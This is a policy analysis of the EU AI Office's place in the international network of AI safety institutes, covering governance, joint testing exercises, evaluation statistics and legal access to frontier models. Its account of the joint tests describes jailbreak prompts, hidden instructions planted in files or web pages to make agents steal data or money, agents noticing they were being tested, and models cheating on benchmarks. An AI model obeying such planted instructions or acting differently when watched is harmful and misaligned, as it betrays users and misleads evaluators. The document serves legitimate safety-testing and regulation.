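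The AI Act is foreign regulation to the United States, where most of the companies with the most capable models are based. The Network's American member therefore has instructions to resist the sort of law that the AI Office enforces.

American interest in the Office's work predates the Trump administration. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington with funding from Microsoft, recommended the Network to US policymakers partly as a way to engage with the AI Office. The Office was about to oversee a code of practice that would apply mainly to American developers, and working with it in the Network would let US experts help develop the norms it might adopt.

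The AI Office has a similar brief, as its founding decision gives it the task of promoting the Union's approach to AI. National advocacy is normal in technical bodies and does little harm as long as members can judge a proposal by the technical reasons given for it. So far, CAISI seems to have gained its influence mainly by contributing work. It hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST says the consensus reached there reflects many of CAISI's efforts. NAAIMES also based its best-practice document mainly on a NIST guide. The Office can best respond by contributing good drafts of its own.

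The US government has also used cruder methods outside the Network. It asked American developers not to give UK AISI new models before release, and withdrew the request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing a new model while the request stood. UK AISI coordinates the Network but depends on the US government for part of its own work, which limits how far it can press that government on anything else.

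### How the members run the Network

At the end of 2024 the Network had no secretariat and no formal procedure for admitting members or taking decisions. Adan and colleagues saw it as "a gathering of various different entities" and not yet as an entity in its own right. The British and American institutes organised the meetings and passed on information, with help from other parts of their governments. CSIS described the leadership as horizontal, with decisions made by consensus or by members opting in.

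The UK's appointment formalised a job its institute was already partly doing. The British government says the coordinator will help shape the members' work, but it claims no authority over them. UK AISI took on turning the agreed practices into more detailed guidance. It described its role as "Network Coordinator in 2026", which may mean a one-year term or may only describe its plans for that year. If the post rotates, the AI Office could apply for it. Some members might then object to a regulator holding it, even though the job consists mostly of organising workshops and collecting comments on drafts.

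Adan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and CSIS both published proposals for the network's structure shortly before its first meeting. The table compares their main ideas with what the members have announced or done since.

| Proposal from 2024 | Source | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Core, associate and observer members | Adan and colleagues | Not adopted |
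| Admission of any country with enough expertise | CSIS | No new members; the same ten met in July 2026 |
| Small secretariat with permanent and rotating posts | Adan and colleagues | Partly overtaken by the UK's role as coordinator |
| More say for members that contribute more | CSIS | No voting rules announced |
| Standing and project-based working groups | Adan and colleagues | Smaller groups share out projects, without a formal system |
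| Joint funding | Adan and colleagues | No common fund announced |
| Meetings about every six months | CSIS | Adopted in practice |
| China as an associate, or Chinese institutions as observers | Adan and colleagues | Not adopted |
| Companies as observers in selected working groups | Adan and colleagues | Companies attend some meetings, without announced observer status |

The members have mostly adopted the ideas that needed no new rules, such as sharing out work informally. For example, the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France each wrote a paper on one of the questions left open in San Diego, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This is cheap and quick, but each project depends on one institute's budget and interest, which is why Adan and colleagues argued for a secretariat and joint funds.

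More members would make the Network more representative and help keep national approaches compatible, but some would bring little expertise or have weak cybersecurity. IAPS proposed tiered membership to address this. Core members would vote, lead working groups and see all shared material. Associates would join working groups and see some of the material, and observers would contribute to particular projects. CSIS preferred a single entry test, with partnerships through the OECD or the G20 for countries that could not yet pass it. The Network has not grown, so neither plan has become urgent.

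China, the hardest case, attended the Seoul summit but stayed outside the plan for a network of institutes. Adan and colleagues thought full exclusion would be a mistake because Chinese developers were so close to the frontier. They suggested inviting particular institutions, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory or a governance institute at Tsinghua University. Even these limited invitations are less likely now, because CAISI aims to counter "authoritarian influence". The AI Office will still need Chinese contacts outside the Network, because the Act also covers Chinese developers that offer their models in the EU.

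On the role of companies, practice has come fairly close to the proposal. Adan and colleagues wanted the Network to use companies' technical expertise without letting them influence its priorities, and recommended either limiting that influence or making it visible. Industry representatives took part in the San Diego and Seoul meetings, and civil society groups also came to Seoul, but the members have not announced rules for limiting or disclosing companies' influence. Adan and colleagues also advised against giving the Network as a whole access to unreleased models. They gave three reasons, all of which still apply: the information was too sensitive to share with ten governments, developers preferred to deal with one institute at a time, and the Network had no way to put pressure on them.

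More recently, Finlay (2026) proposed in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that the Network's institutes work with the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 researchers that published its first assessment in July 2026. Countries outside the Network could then influence what the institutes measure. This arrangement would serve the mission statement's aim of inclusion better than anything the members have announced, provided that the panel advised on priorities and did not have to approve each technical text.

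### A regulator among testers

CSIS compared the members' functions in 2024 and found that only the EU's representative investigated breaches of domestic law. Adan and colleagues made the same distinction. The difference had no practical effect until the Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

Until then the Office had worked in the Network much like any other member. It and the UK coordinated the joint statement on risk assessment for the first meeting, under which assessments should be transparent, comprehensive and reproducible, among other things. In 2025 it was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in a joint exercise on AI agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). This record is good evidence of the Office's technical ability, but weaker evidence of how freely others will talk to it now,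 because both projects predate its enforcement powers and companies may share less when a regulator is present.

The Office could limit itself to technical work, include the Network's methods in EU guidance, or use its seat to seek common rules.

### Technical contributor only

Adan and colleagues expected scientists and technical staff to attend the Network's meetings, not diplomats, which is one argument for keeping to technical work alone. If the Office raised enforcement at a workshop on test design, the other participants might speak more carefully, and CAISI would have a reason to treat every draft as a negotiation over the AI Act.

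The Office also has enough to offer without discussing law, and this technical role would need no new mandate. Its safety unit can write and run tests. The EU's many languages are useful too, because the members agree that evaluations should take account of language and culture. A safeguard that works in English may fail elsewhere.

But the Office is still a regulator when it attends a technical meeting, and foreign partners would be wrong to see it as a purely technical body. Technical choices can have legal effects in Europe. Signatories of the Code of Practice must run evaluations of a certain quality, and the methods that the institutes treat as normal will influence what the Office regards as good enough.

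Supporters of the limited role can answer that they accept the Office has other jobs and want only to restrict what it does in the Network. Work on methods does not require any company's secrets, and the Network publishes its main conclusions, so a developer loses nothing when the Office helps to write them. This answer is convincing for shared methods, but not for discussions of findings about a particular unreleased model. It also does not address the loss to other members. The Office will soon know more than any of them about which test results hold up when a company disputes them in a legal case, and under the limited role it would keep that knowledge to itself.

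### A bridge into EU guidance

As a bridge, the Office would adapt the Network's agreed methods for use under the AI Act. It has a legal basis for this in the decision that created it, in which the European Commission tasked it with facilitating codes of practice "taking into account international approaches" and helping to develop standardised protocols and best practices.

For example, NAAIMES tells evaluators in its best-practice document not to report final results on the same questions they used to adjust their prompts. Evaluators often make these adjustments to get the best performance out of a model. The Office could check that the rule fits the Act, ask the AI Board and the Scientific Panel for their views, and include the rule in guidance for developers. A developer could follow the guidance or show that another method was as good. Evaluators in London or Singapore would then find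 it easier to use a test report written for the Office.

European rules have already had a small influence in the other direction. In a footnote on whether a test measures what it is supposed to, NAAIMES refers evaluators to the Code of Practice, which requires model evaluations to be reproducible and their results to hold outside the test. The footnote is weak evidence that the two sets of requirements are compatible.

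CSIS had hoped that the AI Office might draw on the Network's work when preparing the Code, if that work was mature enough by then. The Code came out in July 2025, a year before the Network's first best-practice document, so the Network's work can inform only later guidance and revisions of the Code.

The main worry about this role is who would write Europe's rules. Officials from ten members, most of them outside the EU, write the Network's drafts, and one of those members says it takes part to advance its own country's interests. Companies attend the meetings. A practice agreed there could become nearly obligatory in Europe without a vote in the European Parliament. It might also be too weak, because a text that needs everyone's agreement tends to contain what everyone already does. The first document covers automated tests with existing question sets and contains little about agents, which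 are likely to matter more in enforcement.

The Office can meet most of this objection by examining each practice separately, consulting on it as it would on a text of its own, and publishing its reasons, so that the decision remains European. It can also adopt a method of measurement and set its own limit, since two governments can measure a model's hacking skill in the same way and disagree about how much skill is too much. Where the Network's practice is weak, the Office can treat it as a minimum and add to it.

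All this takes staff time, and an overworked Office might simply copy what it receives. Even so, acting as a bridge looks like the best use of the Office's seat in the network at present. EU guidance would gain from other institutes' experience, and no other member would have to change its mandate or accept European law.

### A leader in search of common rules

Those who want the Office to lead can point out that a few companies sell the same models in all ten members' markets. If each government writes its own rules, these companies will have to repeat tests and reports without making anyone safer. The Office has more legal power over these companies than any other member, and the European Commission wants it to become "a global reference point" for AI. There is also some political demand for common standards. LBC reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations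 in September 2026 that he wanted the UK to be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards on frontier AI.

CSIS makes a more modest version of the argument, using car safety as an example. If governments share definitions and test procedures, each can set its own limit on a common scale, and a company does not have to prove in ten different ways that its product is safe.

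The Network is poorly suited to negotiating rules, however. Its members are technical bodies that cannot commit their governments, and when they decide by consensus, one refusal can stop a proposal. CAISI could hardly agree to European-style duties under its present instructions, and Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence". If the Office pressed for such duties, the US might withdraw its experts or limit what they could discuss. The other members would then lose American help with methods without getting any rules.

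Advocates of leadership could reply that common rules need not start with binding duties. The Office could first propose shared definitions and a common format for test reports, which willing members could adopt without waiting for the rest. American policy may also change, as the reversal on British access to models suggests. But advocates would then be giving up most of their original ambition. The Network's technical mandate already covers shared definitions and report formats, and the Office could include them in EU guidance by acting as a bridge.

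Politicians who want common rules are also turning to political forums. Burnham intends to make the subject the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency, and Virkkunen is pursuing global rules through similar forums. She does not seem to think that Europe urgently needs new rules of its own. In October 2026, days before about 400 scientists called for a new international oversight body, she told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

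The Office can still lead on a technical subject, as it did with the UK on risk assessment in 2024. AI agents are the obvious choice, because the network's members want to agree on best practice for testing them and the Office has run such tests itself.

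## Joint testing and common methods of measurement

Joint testing means that several institutes run agreed evaluations on the same models and compare the results. The Network's members have published three such exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later one up to October 2026. The models tested are now old, and the members said at the time that they were more interested in how to test than in the scores. The exercises still provide evidence of how much a result depends on the testers' choices. The AI Office needs this evidence more than other members do, because it may have to defend a test result against a developer in court.

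| Exercise | Models | Tests | Languages | Who ran the models | AI Office's recorded part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public question sets | 14 in one of the sets | US, UK, Singapore | None |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B for the language tests | Safeguards against five kinds of harm; cybersecurity | 10 | Singapore, Japan, Australia, UK | Comments, including on the cybersecurity analysis |
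| July 2025 | Unnamed models, some open and some closed | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information; hacking tasks | 9 | Singapore, France, South Korea, UK, Australia, AI Office | Ran hacking tests and analysed the records |

### The pilot of November 2024

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, SQuAD2.0 checks whether a model invents answers that a supplied text does not contain, and MMMLU covers general knowledge in 14 languages. According to NIST, the members knew that the benchmarks, especially the first two, were probably too easy to be informative, but used them to practise testing together.

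The US institute ran the language test, on which the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reports a more useful finding, that minor differences in method, and in the techniques used to get the best out of a model, could affect the results.

### Ten languages and a machine judge

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented at the Paris summit in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account of the language tests. Singapore's staff gave two models up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. Some prompts tried to trick the models into ignoring their safeguards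 (jailbreaking). Others concerned privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. Another model graded the responses, and then people who knew the language graded them again.

On average, the human graders found 85.1 percent of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English. They were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable response to jailbreaking only about half the time.

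The machine judge disagreed with the human graders in 18.9 percent of the Japanese cases and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. The disagreement rate was above 5 percent in six of the ten languages. Disagreements arose most often when a model opened with a warning and then helped anyway. For example, one prompt asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The response explained the practical requirements and recommended legal advice. The machine judge accepted it because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it because it seemed to encourage the test.

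Human graders are imperfect too. In their joint paper for the Paris summit, the members acknowledged that their reviewers had found room for interpretation even within one language, and stressed the need to set the criteria in advance. The Canadian team had translated the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but assessed the responses from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some of the prompts no longer tested anything harmful under Canadian law. A grade from another country may therefore partly reflect that country's law, so the AI Office would need to check for this before using the grade.

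Vij and colleagues also list weaknesses in their method. They took most results from a single run and had few graders per language, and some translations were too literal. They recommend repeated runs, prompts adapted to each culture, and more than two possible grades for responses that are incoherent or off topic.

### Agents in July 2025

In the third exercise, every member except the United States tested AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes two sets of tests, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one on cybersecurity.

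Singapore led the fraud and leakage tests. Each agent received 156 tasks per language and a set of simulated tools, such as an email program. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The remaining tasks were innocent but risky, such as sending information to a person who shared a name with someone else.

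One agent passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the other 23 percent. These figures are hard to interpret because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent request or being unable to use its tools. The Canadian team found that hidden instructions were less effective in Farsi than in English, apparently because the agents weren't capable enough in Farsi to carry them out. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. The French team concluded, reasonably, that each type of task needs its own pass rate.

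Machine judges did worse here than in the second exercise. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human graders in 15 to 36 percent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 percent, and both were usually too lenient. One mistake was treating a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation, which makes it less certain that they would behave the same way outside it.

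The AI Office took part in the cybersecurity tests, which UK AISI led. The AI Office, UK AISI and the Australian institute ran two openly available models on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking tasks, and on Intercode, a set of 79 generally easier ones. All three started from the same settings, with ten attempts at each task, to make sure their set-ups matched. They then varied the settings one at a time. The AI Office also helped analyse the records, as did the Canadian, Kenyan and South Korean institutes.

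Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues credit the Office with running tests but found no sign that it had designed any part of the three exercises. UK AISI provided the statistical framework, and the testers used a version of Cybench written by CAISI, although the United States did not take part. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues warn that published reports may leave out some of the Office's work. Still, the exercises are better evidence that the Office can run tests designed by others than that it can design them itself.

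English and French were the only official EU languages tested in the second and third exercises, so the results give little evidence of whether safeguards work in others, such as Polish or Greek. The machine judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which suggests that the Office should check a judge's ratings against those of native speakers before using it in a new language.

### When a difference between two scores is real

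Suppose two institutes each give a model 100 comparable tasks, and one sees 40 successes and the other 52. The gap of 12 points looks large. But each institute used only a sample of all possible tasks, and a different sample would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how large this chance variation typically is. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, with n tasks each, the standard error of the difference is

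√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With success rates of 40 and 52 percent on 100 tasks each, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. A difference is significant at the usual 95 percent level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, here 13.7 points, so the institutes cannot rule out that the 12-point gap arose by chance. With 400 tasks each and the same success rates, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points and the threshold to about 7, so the gap is clearly significant.

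About 131 tasks each would be just enough to make this gap significant. The institutes would need about 270 each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of that size. Most of the language tests of February 2025 were larger than that, with up to 699 prompts per language, but the tests of July 2025 were all smaller. In the third exercise, for example, one agent passed 57.1 percent of the tasks in English and 47.4 percent in Farsi. This difference of almost 10 points would not be significant if these were independent samples of 156 tasks, though comparing the English and Farsi versions of each task might give a more precise answer. Repeated attempts help less than they seem to, because ten attempts at 79 tasks produce 790 results but no new tasks.

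This calculation accounts only for chance and assumes that both institutes tested in the same way. If one of them used a worse prompt, adding tasks would only give a more precise estimate of a misleading gap. The July 2025 cybersecurity tests give an idea of how much such differences matter.

| Difference between two tests | Effect in the cybersecurity tests |
|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Up to about 6 points on Intercode; not significant overall |
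| One tool fewer | Somewhat lower scores; not significant overall |
| Higher temperature | One model's average Intercode score fell by about 39 percent; the other changed little |
| Token limit | Almost no gain from doubling 2.5 million tokens; low limits cost many successes |
| Faults in the test environment | Signs of a fault in 13 to 40 percent of failures, depending on the model |
| Counting rule for repeated attempts | 49 or 57 points between the strictest and most generous rules, depending on the model |

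The European Commission said when the results came out that small changes in the design of an evaluation can significantly affect them. The evidence supports this for some changes but not others. Prompts and tools mattered less than expected, and none of the prompts the institutes tried made enough difference to explain a 12-point gap. But with 400 tasks each, any gap above 7 points is statistically significant, so a 6-point difference caused by prompting could make a trivial gap look like a finding.

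Removing tools had little effect because the testers removed the agents' direct access to a programming tool but left the programming language installed, and the agents found another way to use it. They needed far more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Seah and colleagues recognise that a real removal might have had a larger effect.

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. The sensitive model solved about two-thirds of the Intercode tasks at an intermediate setting, so a 39 percent fall in its success rate probably means a drop of more than 20 percentage points. The other model also had other limits on its randomness, which may be why its results changed so little. In the fraud and leakage tests, the South Korean institute found no significant effect of temperature on a different model. So even if a setting made no difference to one model, an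 institute cannot assume it will make none to the next.

The exercise limited tokens, not time, but a time limit would probably have a similar effect because it would also cut off unfinished attempts. One model reached a 50 percent success rate on Intercode with 125,000 tokens and gained little after a million. An institute that stopped much earlier would have recorded a far lower score for the same model. More capable models may need much higher limits because they can make use of longer attempts.

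Environment faults can be just as serious. In one Intercode task, the instructions named a file that did not exist, which caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. One model showed signs of a fault in 40 percent of its failures, so faults could have lowered its score by up to about 17 points. The true effect is probably smaller, because the agents could often work around a fault and the testers' keyword search for faults may also have flagged harmless messages.

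The rule for counting repeated attempts had the largest effect. One model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, or 57 percent, in some attempts and failed them in others. From the same logs, an institute that counts a task as solved after one success in ten attempts would report a score 57 percentage points higher than one that requires ten successes. The first rule makes sense if one successful attack is enough to do damage, and the second makes sense if someone wants to rely on an agent every day. Two institutes have to agree on the rule, or at least state it, before comparing their scores.

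### What evaluators should specify, record and report

The eight points that UK AISI published for the Network in February 2026 are mostly general. Evaluators should state the purpose of an evaluation before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, check the quality of their results and state the uncertainty. They should match the test conditions to the question, since measuring the most a model can do takes more work on prompts and settings than measuring its performance in ordinary use. They should report each evaluation separately, make the main findings clear to non-specialists, and consider other languages and cultures.

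*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, turns much of this into instructions. Before testing, evaluators should define exactly which ability they want to measure and what they are leaving out, then explain why the chosen tasks measure that ability. If they use an existing benchmark, they should consider whether it is too easy and whether the model may have seen the questions in training. They must grade every model they compare in the same way, but they can vary the prompts if the aim is to find each model's best performance.

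During the test, evaluators should keep the full logs, including everything the model received and produced and everything a machine judge wrote about it. They should also record:

- the exact version of the model and the company that hosted it;
- the version of the test code;
- the prompts, temperature and other settings, including those they tried and discarded;
- whether the model's safeguards were on, and any attempts to get around them.

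NAAIMES warns that the same model can have noticeably different capabilities depending on which company hosts it. A model's answers can also vary between runs, even at a temperature of zero.

Evaluators should report the uncertainty of each score and how they combined repeated attempts. If they used a machine judge, they should have compared a representative sample of its grades with human grades. They should also report any sign that the model detected it was being tested. They should read the transcripts because a model may reach a high score by cheating, for instance by finding the answers online.

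NAAIMES suggests setting aside 20 to 30 percent of a benchmark's questions for the final result and using most of the rest to adjust prompts and settings. This can leave too small a sample. With a benchmark of 100 questions, at most 30 remain for the reported score. If two institutes each have 25 questions left and see success rates near 50 percent, the standard error of the difference is about 14 percentage points. NAAIMES notes that the percentages are only a starting point and that the absolute number of questions matters more. For small benchmarks such as Cybench, it is better to adjust the settings on other, similar tasks and keep the whole benchmark for the final result.

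At their San Diego meeting in December 2025, the members agreed that evaluators should test whole systems as well as models, but not on how to do so. They also left open how flexible report templates should be, which measures to prioritise when money and staff are short, and what information to share. Members have since written three papers on these questions, which UK AISI summarises. France's paper proposes starting from the decision that a test is meant to inform and asking which results would change it. Canada's paper recommends being as open as possible, while withholding details that could help people misuse a model or that would spoil the test for later use. Singapore's paper recommends realistic test environments and a mix of rule-based, machine and human grading for whole systems.

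As a modest first step, the AI Office could adopt a standard template for the tests it runs or commissions, without waiting for the members to agree. France's approach suits the Office particularly well because a regulator usually tests a model to make a decision.

### Research evidence and enforcement evidence

The July document is for independent evaluators, not for enforcement cases, which are more demanding. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, anyone facing an adverse decision from an EU institution has the right to be heard first and to see their file. Before fining a developer of a general-purpose model, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and let it respond. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A test result used in such a case has to withstand criticism from a company that knows the model better than the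 testers do and has a strong incentive to look for mistakes.

A joint test also has to help show whether the developer fulfilled its legal duties, such as evaluating the model properly and reducing systemic risk. The AI Act does not prohibit a model from solving 52 percent of a set of hacking tasks. The result is more useful when it contradicts something the developer has claimed. If the developer reported that its model solved 20 percent of the tasks and an institute measured 52 percent under comparable conditions, the Office would have good reason to examine how the developer had tested the model.

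The Office or an independent expert must also be able to repeat the test and get a similar result. Neither could check the published results this way in a case against a particular developer, because Seah and colleagues do not name the models they tested, and Vij and colleagues name theirs but do not say which score belongs to which. That is fair in research about methods, but in an enforcement case the Office would have to name the model and test the same version again. This is easy if anyone can download the model. A closed model may change or disappear, so its developer would have to preserve the tested version or give the Office access to it.

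The right of reply conflicts with good testing. To challenge a result properly, the developer needs to see the tasks, the model's responses and the grading. Once it has seen the tasks, it can train its next model on them, intentionally or not, and the test loses its value. Canada's institute recommends withholding the most sensitive material from publication, but withholding it from a company facing a fine is harder to justify. The Office could disclose the tasks its decision depends on and keep a separate set of similar ones for future tests. This costs more, but a test that the developer cannot examine would be a weak basis for a penalty.

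The Office needs good records to survive a court challenge. With the logs and version numbers that NAAIMES calls for, it could answer many of a developer's questions, including whether it tried 50 prompts and reported only the most alarming result. Doing so would be legitimate if the aim was to find the most the model can do, but misleading as a description of the model's usual behaviour. NAAIMES does not explain how to prove that nobody altered the logs, so the Office would have to arrange that itself, for example by storing a protected copy and recording everyone who had access.

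Small errors would also matter more in a Commission decision than they do in research. In the main text of their report, Seah and colleagues write that Model E's success fell as temperature rose, but in their key findings they attribute the fall to Model F. The sections on Farsi and French give different English pass rates for the same model, 57.1 and 60 percent. Neither discrepancy affects the lessons about method, but a developer's lawyers would use errors like these to question the rest of the decision.

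The Office should not base a finding against a developer on machine judges alone, because their disagreement rates are up to 41 percent. People would need to grade every response that the Office's case depends on, preferably with two people using written criteria and working separately from each other. They should apply EU law where the answer depends on law. Machine judges can still help the Office search thousands of responses for the few that need attention.

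The 95 percent level is a scientific convention, not a legal rule. A 12-point gap that is not significant with 100 tasks does not prove that two models are equally dangerous, and the Office need not ignore it. How strong the evidence must be should depend on the action the Office plans to take. An uncertain result from a joint exercise can justify questioning the developer or running a larger test, and delay could cause harm if the suspected capability is dangerous. The Office should base a restriction or fine on a test it has repeated under controlled conditions and on the developer's response to that test.

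To defend that test, the Office's own staff must be able to explain each choice in it. They can use British or American software, as they did in 2025, but if only its developers in London or Washington understand a disputed setting, the Office would depend on a foreign institute to defend a European decision. The Office should therefore design and lead at least one set of tests in the next joint exercise, including the grading, and ask another institute to try to reproduce the results.

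## How the AI Office can get access to frontier models

The AI Office can download and test an open model, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed one. A developer may give access because the law requires it or because it has made a voluntary agreement. In 2026 it became clear that the developer may also need its own government's permission to give access. The AI Office relies mainly on legal power and UK AISI on voluntary agreements, but both need models from American companies, so a US government decision can affect access for either of them.

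Access can take several forms. Documents show what a developer has tested and how. An interface lets testers send prompts to the model and record its responses. The weights, which are the numbers that training produced, let testers run and alter the model on their own computers.

### Requests for documents

The Office normally starts with Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission ask a developer for the documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to judge compliance. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

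The Commission first used this power in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is probably wrong because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Virkkunen about them on 26 August.

One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A second set concerned safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, and how they monitor its use after release. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. The answers could show the Office which institutes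 have tested which models, and under what conditions.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients but confirmed they included some developers of the most advanced models. Others received no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. In October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. That number more likely refers to the copyright requests.

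It is not entirely clear how binding the requests were. Mondaq calls them formal and legally binding, but Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". A company may decline a simple request when the Office investigates an AI system. For models, however, Euractiv reports that companies are legally required to answer, and that a company that ignores the first request receives a second and may then be fined. The August letters therefore seem to have been legally binding, but with no immediate penalty for ignoring them.

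### Evaluating the model itself

Documents contain only what the developer chose to test and record. An evaluation under Article 92 can provide more information, but the Office must consult the AI Board first. The Commission can then request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the procedure. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* lists the regulation's subjects, including technical access, the selection of independent experts, developers' access to the case file and the protection of confidential information. Under Article 2, as published on EUR-Lex, a decision requesting access must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, including a time limit. It may also set minimum requirements for connection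 speed and capacity.

These technical requirements matter because a developer could otherwise provide access that was too slow to be useful. For example, ten attempts at each of the 79 Intercode hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, could use almost 2 billion tokens. At 100 tokens per second, this would take about 229 days on one connection, or a little over two days on 100 connections running at once. Most attempts would end before reaching the token limit, but the Office would still need to agree on capacity with the developer before the test begins.

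According to CMS, the consultation draft of the regulation covered access to interfaces, source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. An interface is enough to check whether a released chatbot refuses dangerous requests. To measure what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards, testers need either a version without them or the weights, so that they can remove the safeguards themselves. The Office would find it harder to justify demanding the weights, and it would have to protect them from theft.

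Evaluators also need protection from the developer. According to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*, the draft allowed safeguards for the integrity and confidentiality of evaluations. One sensible safeguard would be to stop the developer from reading the test tasks in its own logs, at least until it needs them to contest a result.

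PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* points out that the regulation creates no new duties for developers. The powers it supports also have a gap, because enforcement starts only in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025. This matters less for frontier models, because developers replace them quickly, but many products still use older models.

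### Corrective measures and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A developer that blocked the evaluation could therefore delay such an order. The Act does not set this condition for orders to restrict or withdraw the model, but the Commission would still have to show that such an order was necessary and appropriate.

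Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for refusing access, ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer. The breach must be intentional or negligent, and the size of the fine depends on the breach's nature, gravity and duration. The maximum, 3 percent of turnover for a large company, is the same as for other breaches. Few companies would pay that much to avoid a test. But a fine does not give the Office access to the model, and a developer could choose to leave the European market rather than hand over its weights.

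A fine could also have serious political consequences. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another digital law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". But Touzet of SaferAI told her that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably shape enforcement for years. If the Office never insists on access, developers will learn that they can negotiate over it.

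### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Office does not have to carry out every evaluation itself. The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed under the Code, or if the developer searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account.

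After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. An AI safety institute could presumably serve as an evaluator before or after release. The developer would still choose the evaluator, but choosing an institute would help it meet its commitments in Europe.

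These rules depend on who counts as qualified and independent. The AI Office held a workshop on both questions and published a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. An evaluator can't easily be independent when the developer selects and pays it. A public institute has no such financial tie, but it isn't completely independent either if it relies on developers' goodwill for its next test. The Office could reduce the problem by asking for the evaluator's full report, including the limits on access and time, rather than the developer's summary.

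Meta has not signed the Code. It can show in another way that it evaluates its models properly, and the Office would have to examine its method separately. According to Soares, X signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on outside evaluation.

### Britain's voluntary access

UK AISI can often test a model earlier than the Office can. Under voluntary agreements with the main developers, it receives models before release, when the developer can still change them or postpone the launch. UK AISI says that it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 in this way in late 2024.

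Developers have reasons to agree. They get a free test from government specialists and can correct faults before customers or attackers find them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. A company's engineers can probably also speak more openly to an institute that cannot fine them.

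But the same company decides which models the institute sees, when and for how long. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain would need legislation to change this. In September 2026, a letter published by UK Parliament asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether it was considering statutory requirements.

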